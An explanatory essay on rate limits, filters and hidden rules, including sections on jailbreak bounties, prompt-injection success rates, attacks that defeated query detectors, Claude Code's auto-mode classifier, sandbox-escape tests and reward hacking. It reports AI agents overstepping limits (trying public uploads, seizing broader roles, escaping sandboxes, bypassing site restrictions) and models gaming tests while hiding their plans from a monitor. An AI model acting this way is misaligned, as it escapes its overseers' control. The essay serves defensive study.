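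An older standard, OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, limits each account to 100 failed attempts an hour. That allows 876,000 guesses a year, enough to try 88% of all six-digit codes. The same limit protects a random password of eight lower-case letters very well, because there are about 209 billion possible passwords of that kind.

Both limits protect one account at a time, but some attackers don't care whose account they get into. If a million customers each have a random six-digit code, one guess per account will open one account on average, and 100 guesses per account will open about 100. Passwords are usually worse because many people choose the same ones. If one customer in 200 uses the most popular password, trying it once on every account opens 5,000 of them. OWASP therefore recommends blocking the most common passwords from earlier leaks.

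A site can also count failures by internet address, but an attacker may use thousands of addresses, and a single address may be shared by thousands of honest students. The failure rate across all accounts can be more informative. If 2% of logins normally fail and one morning 30% do, someone is probably guessing, even if no account has had more than one failure.

### Locking out the owner

Anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the account locks. A bidder could do this to lock a rival out during the last few minutes of an auction. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, a copy of another NIST standard, explains that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because people can misuse them this way.

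Strict limits also annoy users when nobody is attacking. In *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user asked ARIN, which manages internet addresses in North America, to stop locking accounts after five failed logins and move closer to NIST's limit of 100.

OWASP lists gentler measures, such as puzzles that are hard for programs to solve, growing delays, and extra checks when someone logs in from a new device or place. If the delay starts at one second and doubles after each failure, someone who mistypes a password three times waits a total of seven seconds. The total wait grows to 17 minutes after ten failures and 12 days after 20. An attacker could still make the owner wait by failing repeatedly, so the site might keep a separate count for devices the owner has used before.

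### Public tests of AI filters

A login usually has one right answer, but countless wordings may get past a filter on an AI model. Because nobody knows how many there are, the enforcer can't calculate a safe number of tries in advance and has to let people try and see what happens.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic wrote principles about allowed and forbidden content, used its model Claude to generate many examples of both, and trained the filters on them. In February 2025, it invited the public to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight of its forbidden questions about chemical weapons.

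Over a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 hours each. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

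Anthropic points out two ways the public test was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them and close any gap it found.

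A universal jailbreak is also a problem for any limit on tries per person. Finding one may take thousands of attempts, but everyone who receives it needs only one attempt. If a provider allows each user 100 blocked requests, 1,000 people who share their results can make 100,000 blocked requests between them.

The successor to these filters has done better. The first version checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter that checks both together. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports that this reduced the number of high-risk flaws found per attempt by a factor of 2.2. Testers spent 1,700 hours on the complete system and made 198,000 attempts, but found only one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. Because this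 estimate rests on one success, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

Reading both sides took 50% more computing, so Anthropic added a detector that uses little computing to screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to the thorough filter. This also reduces false alarms. As a hypothetical example, if the detector flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the thorough filter wrongly blocked 1% of those, users would see a refusal in 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Anthropic measured the same overall rate in a month of real use, down from 0.38% for the older filters.

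Outside testers have also found that some models now take longer to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, broke every system it tested, but the time it needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

There is less evidence on the newest models. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through, an attacker who could try 100 independent variations would probably succeed at least once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity cybersecurity jailbreak.

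### What 100 tries reveal

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that about 0.1% of single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, compared with 5% to 6% after 100 "adaptive" attempts. The rise alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything, because 100 independent tries at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time.

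The attackers may not have had a chance to learn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives nearly the same results for Opus 4.7 on what appears to be the same test, 6.0% with extended reasoning and 4.8% without. According to the card, the attacks came from a pool that people had refined earlier against various models, so they were not adapted to Opus 4.7's answers during those 100 attempts.

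A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. In July, 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 tries, on a set of 1,130 attacks. By September Gray Swan had enlarged the set to 1,804, and 4.8% succeeded against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Newer attacks probably contributed to the increase for Opus 5, though some of it may come from changes in how Gray Swan ran the test.

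Gray Swan's adaptive tool, which refines its attacks in response to the model, better shows what persistence can achieve. The table shows results for models with extended reasoning on. The "formula" column again assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model and task | Extra safeguards | Success per attempt | Formula for 200 attempts | Scenarios beaten within 200 attempts |
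|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, coding | No | 2.34% | 99% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7, coding | Yes | 0.43% | 58% | 25% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | No | 7.14% | over 99% | 50% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | Yes | 5.11% | over 99% | 57% |

In the coding tests, safeguards cut the success rate per attempt by about four-fifths, but the share of scenarios beaten within 200 attempts fell by less than three-fifths. In the computer-use tests, safeguards made no clear difference after 200 attempts, and the apparent increase comes from a single success in 200 attempts at one of only 14 scenarios. Safeguards that make each attempt less likely to succeed therefore protect much better if the attacker also has few attempts.

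Prompt injection attempts are hard to limit because the attacker may not have an account with the AI provider. Someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and wait for each owner's AI model to read it. Each user sees only one suspicious email, so only a provider that compares emails across users can detect the campaign.

### Watching behaviour across many requests

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) found that an attacker who learns only whether each request was flagged can get past the strongest filters, given hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans. AISI says repeated flags on an ordinary account would probably lead to a ban. It concludes that improving the filters may not be enough, and recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures.

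The simplest pattern to watch is the number of flags. Suppose a search takes 100,000 queries and the filter flags half of them. If the provider closes an account after 50 flags, each account lasts for about 100 queries, so the search takes 1,000 accounts. At $10 each, they cost $10,000. The provider can raise the price by requiring a phone number or proof of identity, although stolen accounts may be cheaper. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has a similar limit on blocked actions, but there the agent is the AI model itself.

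Most honest users would never notice such a limit. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 5,000 requests a year gets two or three flags. But some users get many more false alarms than others. A biologist who sends 20 requests every working day and has one in ten flagged would reach 50 flags in five weeks.

Providers can adjust the filters or treat known users differently. At the June launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Fable 5's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and that under 5% of sessions triggered them. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in biomedical research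 or cybersecurity can apply to use the same model with fewer restrictions. An organisation that has proved its identity also has more to lose from a ban than an anonymous user with a new account.

### Detection that remembers

Counting flags misses an agent whose requests mostly get through. In 2019 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who were studying attacks on image-recognition programs, proposed checking how similar an account's queries are to one another. In these attacks, the attacker makes small changes to a picture until the program mislabels it, for example as a dog instead of a cat. Each picture may look innocent, but the attacker has to send thousands of nearly identical ones.

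Their detector turns each picture into a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar pictures get similar lists. It stores the lists for each account and measures how far each new list is from the closest earlier ones. Someone sorting holiday photos mostly sends pictures whose lists are far apart, while an attacker sends pictures whose lists cluster together. When the lists get too close, the provider can shut down the account. The searches that Nelson and colleagues designed for convex checks would produce similar clusters.

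Memory of this kind is useful even if the agent knows about it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) note in *Dashed Line Defense* that it limits how many queries an attacker can make, so attackers have to get more out of each one. Other defences alter a program's reported scores to mislead attackers who follow them. Fu and colleagues show that these defences can be fragile. Under attack, a program with an earlier defence of this type was still right 61.7% of the time, but only 41.5% once the attacker adapted. Their own version withstands that adaptation, but it has no effect on an attacker who looks only at the final label.

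Detection by similarity has not held up well on its own. Chen, Carlini and Wagner themselves designed attacks that disguise the connection between queries. In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues tested newer detectors of the same kind, which rejected any query too similar to earlier ones. They used these rejections to learn how each detector worked, then kept their attacks within its limits. Success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several sets of images. An agent could experiment with the detector itself, because its immediate rejections were feedback.

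Requests in ordinary language are probably harder to compare than pictures, because two requests can have the same purpose and share hardly any words. Providers also have to keep retraining detectors that look for known kinds of jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that detectors trained at one time did poorly against later jailbreaks.

### Privacy and false alarms

A provider can compare queries only if it keeps some record of them. Keeping records longer catches agents that query slowly, and comparing accounts catches agents that spread their queries across several, but both require the provider to keep more information about honest users. Storing each query as a short list of numbers instead of the original text or picture protects privacy somewhat, but the lists still contain some information about the queries because the provider needs them to find similar ones.

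*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations that test AI models independently did not run all their questions on Fable 5, because Anthropic's new data retention policy would have let the company keep them. They had good reason, since a secret question loses its value once a developer has seen it. Retaining data may help catch attackers, but in this case it also made it harder for outsiders to examine the model.

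Watching for patterns can also flag honest users, such as a photographer who uploads 30 shots of the same bird or a student who rephrases a question five times because the answers were confusing. If attackers are rare, even a very accurate detector will mostly flag honest people. Say a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of them attackers, and its detector catches every attacker but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags about 101,000 people, and only about 1% of them are attackers. Closing all those accounts automatically would be unfair to about 100,000 people. The provider could instead use the flags to decide whom to investigate, or look for several independent warning signs before acting.

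### Penalties that arrive late

An enforcer that detects a pattern can wait before reacting. Valve, the company behind the game Counter-Strike, runs a program that looks for cheating software on players' computers. Valve may wait days or weeks before permanently banning a player the program catches. If bans were immediate, the developer of a cheat could try a new version each day and see which ones Valve recognised. By the time a delayed ban arrives, a player may have used a dozen versions, and the developer can't tell which one Valve detected.

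Valve needs to protect its methods because they don't last long. Its co-founder Gabe Newell told players in 2014 that a test for one group of cheats had worked for 13 days before the sellers found a way round it, and called this fairly typical. If the first bans had followed within minutes, the sellers would probably have reacted sooner.

A developer can tell which version Valve caught by using a separate account for each one, but the delay still slows the developer down. For the hidden limit between 0 and 1,024, binary search takes ten trials, each of which depends on the result of the one before, so with a three-week delay it takes 30 weeks. An agent could instead test 1,023 values at once, each from its own account, and have the answer in three weeks. With 62 accounts it would take six weeks, using 31 to find the right block of 32 values and 31 more to find the position within the block.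 Delay is therefore most effective when accounts are expensive.

During the delay, other people suffer the harm. A cheater who plays three ten-player matches a day for three weeks plays 63 matches, each with nine other players. Delay can also weaken deterrence at first, as it did in the Haifa simulator among drivers who couldn't see the cameras and learned of their fines by email. Valve could reduce the harm by matching suspected cheaters with one another until they are banned, but a cheater who noticed the change would gain some of the information the delay was meant to withhold.

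A company that runs an AI model has to block an answer explaining how to make a chemical weapon immediately, so the agent learns that this request failed. But the company can delay closing the account so that the agent doesn't know whether anyone has noticed the pattern in its requests. Meanwhile, the company can investigate and apply a stricter filter to that account, since one of the agent's next requests might otherwise get through.

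## What do AI agents do when a rule blocks them?

AI agents that work on a computer often run into rules that stop them from running a command or opening a website. Unlike outsiders who attack a provider's filters, these agents usually run into a rule while doing a task someone gave them. They may stop, ask for permission or look for another way to finish. The risk of looking for another way depends partly on how quickly they can work out a rule nobody has explained to them.

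### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of AI reasoning, measures the ability to learn rules by trial and error with 135 small computer games called ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to work out what each action does and how to win.

Random play rarely works. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, apart from the easy opening levels. The scoring also penalises wasted moves. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and an AI model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

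(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study with 458 participants. Ten members of the public tried each game without preparation, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people solved each game, not that every participant solved all of them.

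When the games came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in early July, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later that month and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Astra version of GPT-6 used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

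### Why memory matters

The highest scores depend on letting the model keep its earlier reasoning. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores of the three newer models in this table.

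| Model | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

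Memory even made up for limited reasoning before each move. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, because it could rule out options that had already failed.

An enforcer could slow an agent down by making it start each session afresh, but only if the agent can't save notes. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of moves. It records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, and can reread them later. The agent scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard using an openly available model on a single graphics card, so this ability isn't confined to the largest companies' systems.

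Some agents also write programs to model the rules. In one maze game with guards, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. The model first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

Those patrols follow fixed rules, like everything else in ARC-AGI-3. The designers also made sure people could learn each game within about 20 minutes, and a player loses only some moves in a failed attempt. A model that scores 100% on these games may learn much more slowly if an enforcer randomises its checks or penalises failures, and it still has no way to find a random 128-digit code.

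The scores may also overstate how well models handle unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize believes developers trained models, intentionally or not, on material resembling its two earlier tests. As evidence, it cites a model that used the right number for each colour in a puzzle without being given the numbering. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the published ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but doesn't rule it out.

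### How auto mode works

In Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the model Claude writes and runs programs on a user's computer. As a safeguard, the tool originally asked the user before each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, but such a high rate suggests that many users had stopped reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the requests.

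In August 2026 Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default on several of its plans. Before Claude takes an action, Claude Code applies any permission rules the user has set, except rules so broad that they would allow almost anything. A separate classifier then reviews the action, looking for ones that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. For instance, it checks whether Claude is about to send code to a private or a public repository, because a command that is routine with a private repository can leak code if the repository is public.

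If the classifier finds nothing wrong, the action goes ahead without any message to the user. If it blocks the action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

The first limit stops an agent that keeps running into the same obstacle, and the second stops one whose blocked actions are scattered among permitted ones. NIST's limit on failed logins has no equivalent of the second limit. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

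Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude had to upload a report to an internal drive and the upload failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. The original upload had failed because of an ordinary fault, not a rule, but Claude responded by trying something much riskier. In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. A check that reviewed only the user's original request would have missed both problems.

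### Testers against the classifier

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

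The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. By subtraction, both missed the remaining 110. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

People might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose. The 89% also doesn't account for the harmless actions that auto mode blocks, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block, but this figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an earlier announcement, acknowledges that the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions. The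 classifier can also let a risky action through if the user's wishes are ambiguous or it knows too little about the user's systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

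Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more demanding test. Over two weeks, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

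Some of this improvement could have come from fixing the particular attacks that Anthropic had seen. But Apollo had kept a second set of attacks hidden from Anthropic. On these, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of this set too, it now missed just under 8%, so most of the gain carried over to new attacks. The attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude normally tries, so the classifier's miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

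All of these results come from Anthropic's own publications, and Anthropic sells the product. Outside companies ran some of the tests, but Anthropic chose what to report.

### Another try or a full stop

Telling a blocked agent to look for another route gives it more attempts. Suppose an agent keeps trying new versions of one forbidden action, and the classifier misses each version with a probability of 7%. If the misses are independent, the repetition formula gives the following chances that at least one version gets through.

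| When the agent has to stop | Tries | Chance that one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| At the first block | 1 | 7% |
| After three blocks in a row | 3 | 20% |
| After 20 blocks in a session | 20 | 77% |

The real chances may be lower, because the classifier will probably reject close variations for the same reason. They could be higher if the agent learns from each block, as Opus 5 did when it worked around the filter that had wrongly blocked it.

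Anthropic uses a stricter rule when it tests models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that monitors for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the model can't try again in that session.

The same rule would cause more trouble in everyday work than in testing, because a tester can rerun an interrupted test but a user might lose a night's work. If a classifier wrongly blocked one harmless action in 1,000, and a long task took 500 actions, about 39% of such tasks would end early unnecessarily. Under auto mode's rule, a single mistaken block does little harm because Claude can usually find another acceptable way to continue.

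When auto mode reaches its limits, it also hands control to people, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. That may matter less if the requests are rare, because someone who hears from Claude Code only after three blocks has more reason to look closely than someone answering the fiftieth routine question. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. But even at the start of a session, the testers approved more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands.

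### Telling the agent where the boundary is

Some agents cross a boundary because nobody has made it clear to them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic test of this problem. The test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Without extra safeguards, recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

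The simplest remedy was to change the instructions. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, the new instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked the permission it needed. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. The newest models then made such attempts in about 2% of cases or fewer.

This suggests that most of these agents were not set on finishing the task by any means. Similarly, a speed limit sign slows a driver who didn't know the limit, but has little effect on one who knows it and is late for a flight. If most agents had been like the late driver, a description of the boundary would have changed little, and might even have shown them where to look for a way around it.

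The agents may have lacked permission to stop as well as information. The original task descriptions stressed speed and wide searching, and never mentioned stopping as an acceptable result. The new instructions made it acceptable to leave a task unfinished. Some agents may have recognised the boundary all along but crossed it because they thought the user wanted them to finish. Those that still crossed the boundary under the new instructions may have been set on their goal or may have misread the instructions, and the enforcer can't rely on words to stop them in either case.

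Anthropic therefore tried adding two more safeguards, a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and auto mode's review of each action. With all three in place, five models never used outside resources without a reasonable justification, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of cases. This measure is narrower than the earlier one, since a model can reach outside the sandbox without using what it finds. The test had about 1,700 scenarios, so if each model went through all of them once, a model with a count of zero could still have a true rate of up to about 0.2%.

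A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a blog commentary, relays Anthropic's caution that this may partly explain the newer models' results. If the new instructions make a model more careful, they should have much the same effect in real work, because a company can use the same wording there. But if the model is reacting to something artificial in the scenario, such as a password left within easy reach, the improvement may disappear outside the test. Anthropic also warns against treating the results as estimates of how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

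### When training tries the check

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 learns within a session without changing its *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. What it learns is lost when the session ends unless someone keeps its notes. Training does change the weights, so every later copy of the model starts with what the model learned in training.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a huge number of tasks and a program scores each attempt. Training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If a check determines the score, training also reinforces attempts that get past the check without doing the task, even if the model never set out to find a way past it. For example, a company might reward a model whenever the code it writes passes a set of automatic tests. Code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers earns the same reward as code that works.

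Even a rare workaround can spread during training. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a task pass half the time, but once in 10,000 attempts it uses a workaround that always passes. Someone who watched 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of never seeing the workaround. If each round of training scales the frequency of each approach in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of workarounds to honest attempts doubles each round.

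| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that use the workaround |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

In real training, the model may also get better at solving the task honestly. The workaround then spreads more slowly, and it stops spreading once honest attempts always pass. The danger is therefore greatest when a task is very hard or impossible and the check is easy to fool.

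Several laboratories have reported problems of this kind, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned during training to cheat on coding tests. They used a second model to monitor its written reasoning, which often included explicit plans to cheat. When they penalized these plans in training, some of the cheating stopped. But with enough of this training, the model learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning and kept cheating.

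The habit can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks where those methods worked. It learned to cheat on the tasks and also began to mislead people and sabotage work in other situations. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated there, but it largely stopped misbehaving elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer associating the shortcuts with breaking rules.

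Training may have contributed to more recent incidents too. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real online forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic’s sandbox just touched the real internet* (claudenews, 2026), the company suspects that generous rewards in reinforcement learning taught its models to count a workaround as a success, which is plausible but not established.

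Training can also teach a model to stop at a boundary. In the Siren test without extra safeguards, Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of cases, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers think training on examples and tasks with clear limits may have helped, but they don't fully understand the improvement.

A company that uses a check in training can't use the same check to find out whether the training worked. Suppose a monitor detects nine out of ten kinds of workaround, and the company lowers the reward whenever the monitor detects one. Training discourages those nine, and the tenth is the only one that still earns a reward. The monitor's reports then fall to zero, just as they would if the model had stopped cheating.

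To distinguish these cases, the company needs a second check that doesn't affect the reward. Apollo's secret attacks served as this check for auto mode. But if the company keeps retraining until the model passes, the second check also becomes less reliable with repeated use, as Kaggle's public leaderboard does.

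## Should rules be hidden or published?

Apollo kept some of its attacks secret so that Anthropic couldn't tune auto mode to them. Examiners hide their questions for the same reason. As Ederer, Holden and Meyer recount in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, because candidates who don't know which part of the syllabus the test will cover have to study all of it. But candidates still need to see the syllabus, which corresponds to the rules. If an enforcer hides the rules too, people who want to follow them can't tell what to do and will find it hard to challenge a wrong decision.

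### Hiding what counts

U.S. News, which ranks American law schools, published the weight of each part of its score, such as 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' job placement. According to Ederer and colleagues, some schools took advantage of this by enrolling fewer full-time students, which raised the median test score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

Ederer and colleagues model this problem with an employee who has two tasks, both of which matter to the employer. One task is easier for the employee, but only she knows which. The employer pays in proportion to performance on each task. They prove that if the employer publishes the rates, it can't get both kinds of employee to work on both tasks, even by letting them choose from a menu of rates.

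The employer can do better by announcing two pay schemes and tossing a coin to choose between them after the work is done. Suppose the employee has ten hours. One scheme pays $20 for each hour on task A and nothing for task B, and the other does the reverse. If she spends all ten hours on A, she earns either $200 or nothing. If she spends five hours on each, she earns $100 for certain. An employee who dislikes risk will therefore spend some time on the harder task.

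This insurance is usually incomplete. If she spends six hours on A and four on B, she earns $120 or $80, and the employer has to raise her average pay to make up for the remaining risk. Ederer and colleagues show that secrecy isn't worth this cost in any of three situations:

- The employer already knows which task she finds easier, so it can adjust the published rates.
- She hardly minds risk, so she spends all her time on the easier task and takes the gamble.
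- The employer doesn't have much need for a balance between the tasks.

They also prove that secrecy works better under certain conditions, such as when the employee finds one task only slightly easier than the other, or when she strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure her performance accurately. These results are about a model, and a real law school dean may be more willing to gamble than the employee in it.

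The result of the coin toss is the only secret in this scheme, much as the key is under Kerckhoffs's principle. The employer has to toss the coin again every year, because if the choice never changed, the first pay slip would reveal it.

### Which tax returns get audited

US tax law makes taxpayers' duties public but lets the IRS hide how it chooses returns to audit. Under the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS does not have to disclose its selection standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement.

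Congress added this clause in 1981 because of two researchers, Susan and Philip Long, who had asked the IRS for data from its surveys of how well people comply with tax law. The IRS used the same data to build a formula that scores each return by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. In *Long v. IRS* (1984), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the IRS's assertion alone was not enough to keep the data secret. A judge has to decide independently whether disclosure would do serious harm, and the IRS has to prove that it would. The judge can examine the evidence in private so that the review doesn't expose the formula.

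The Longs eventually lost on this point when the Ninth Circuit, in *Long v. IRS* (1989), let the IRS withhold the data behind the formula because even part of it could help an expert understand the formula. The IRS released statistical tables from its surveys, so outsiders could study how many people comply without learning which returns attract attention.

The IRS also withholds individual scores, according to legal advice from its lawyers, published by Tax Notes as *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019). A taxpayer who saw her score every year could work out which deductions raised it. Without the score, she learns only whether she was audited, and she gets one trial a year. A binary search with ten steps would take her ten years, even if every answer were reliable. A firm that prepares thousands of returns could probably learn more by comparing which of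 its clients the IRS audits.

Secrecy makes it harder for the public to notice a biased or badly designed formula, so someone with access has to check it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. The IRS could leave 65 of them out of its public list because they were sensitive or were research projects. Even on the internal list, more than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the agency would benefit, and several tools that help build criminal cases were missing.

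FedScoop reports that GAO also found the IRS had not properly documented the variables in AI models it used to select samples of returns for audit. Reviewers with full access to a secret model still can't check it well if the agency hasn't recorded what goes into it.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen developed a general theory of such arrangements in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). A *conduct rule* tells the public what to do, and a *decision rule* tells officials how to respond when someone breaks it. Dan-Cohen imagined the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, each hearing only its own rules. The public would hear that crime is forbidden. Judges would hear that they should excuse someone who committed a crime under a serious threat. People who don't know about this excuse have more reason to resist a threat, but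 a judge can still show mercy to someone who gave in.

In Říčany, the speed limit is the conduct rule and the hidden threshold for a ticket is the decision rule. If the town published the threshold, many drivers would probably treat it as the real limit.

Both of these hidden rules are more lenient than the public ones, so nobody who obeys the published rule is harmed by not knowing the hidden one. A town that used a secret rule to fine people for driving at 45 km/h in a 50 zone would treat them unfairly, because they could not have known how to avoid the fine. Audit selection falls between the harmless cases and the unfair one. A hidden formula may put an honest taxpayer through a tiresome audit, but it doesn't change how much she owes.

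Defendants, lawyers and journalists hear what judges decide, and every decision reveals something about the rule behind it. An enforcer can therefore keep a decision rule secret for longer if each agent sees few decisions, as with audits, or if each decision reveals little about the rule.

### Reasons without the whole rule

Users need to know why a website closed their account in order to appeal. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give an explanation when they remove or hide a post, stop payments or suspend an account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. The company has to state the facts it relied on, which law or term the user broke, whether it used automated tools, and how to appeal. A general message, like the one a login page shows for every failed attempt, would not be enough.

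Such explanations also help people testing the filter. A seller who is told that one listing broke the rule on weapons and another the rule on medicines learns more about the filter than a seller who gets the same message for both. The act limits this problem by exempting deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes, which covers much spam. It also requires only as much detail as is reasonably possible, including what the user needs for an effective appeal. A photographer can argue that a picture is medical, not sexual, without knowing that the filter gave it a score of 0.83 or that the cut-off is 0.8.

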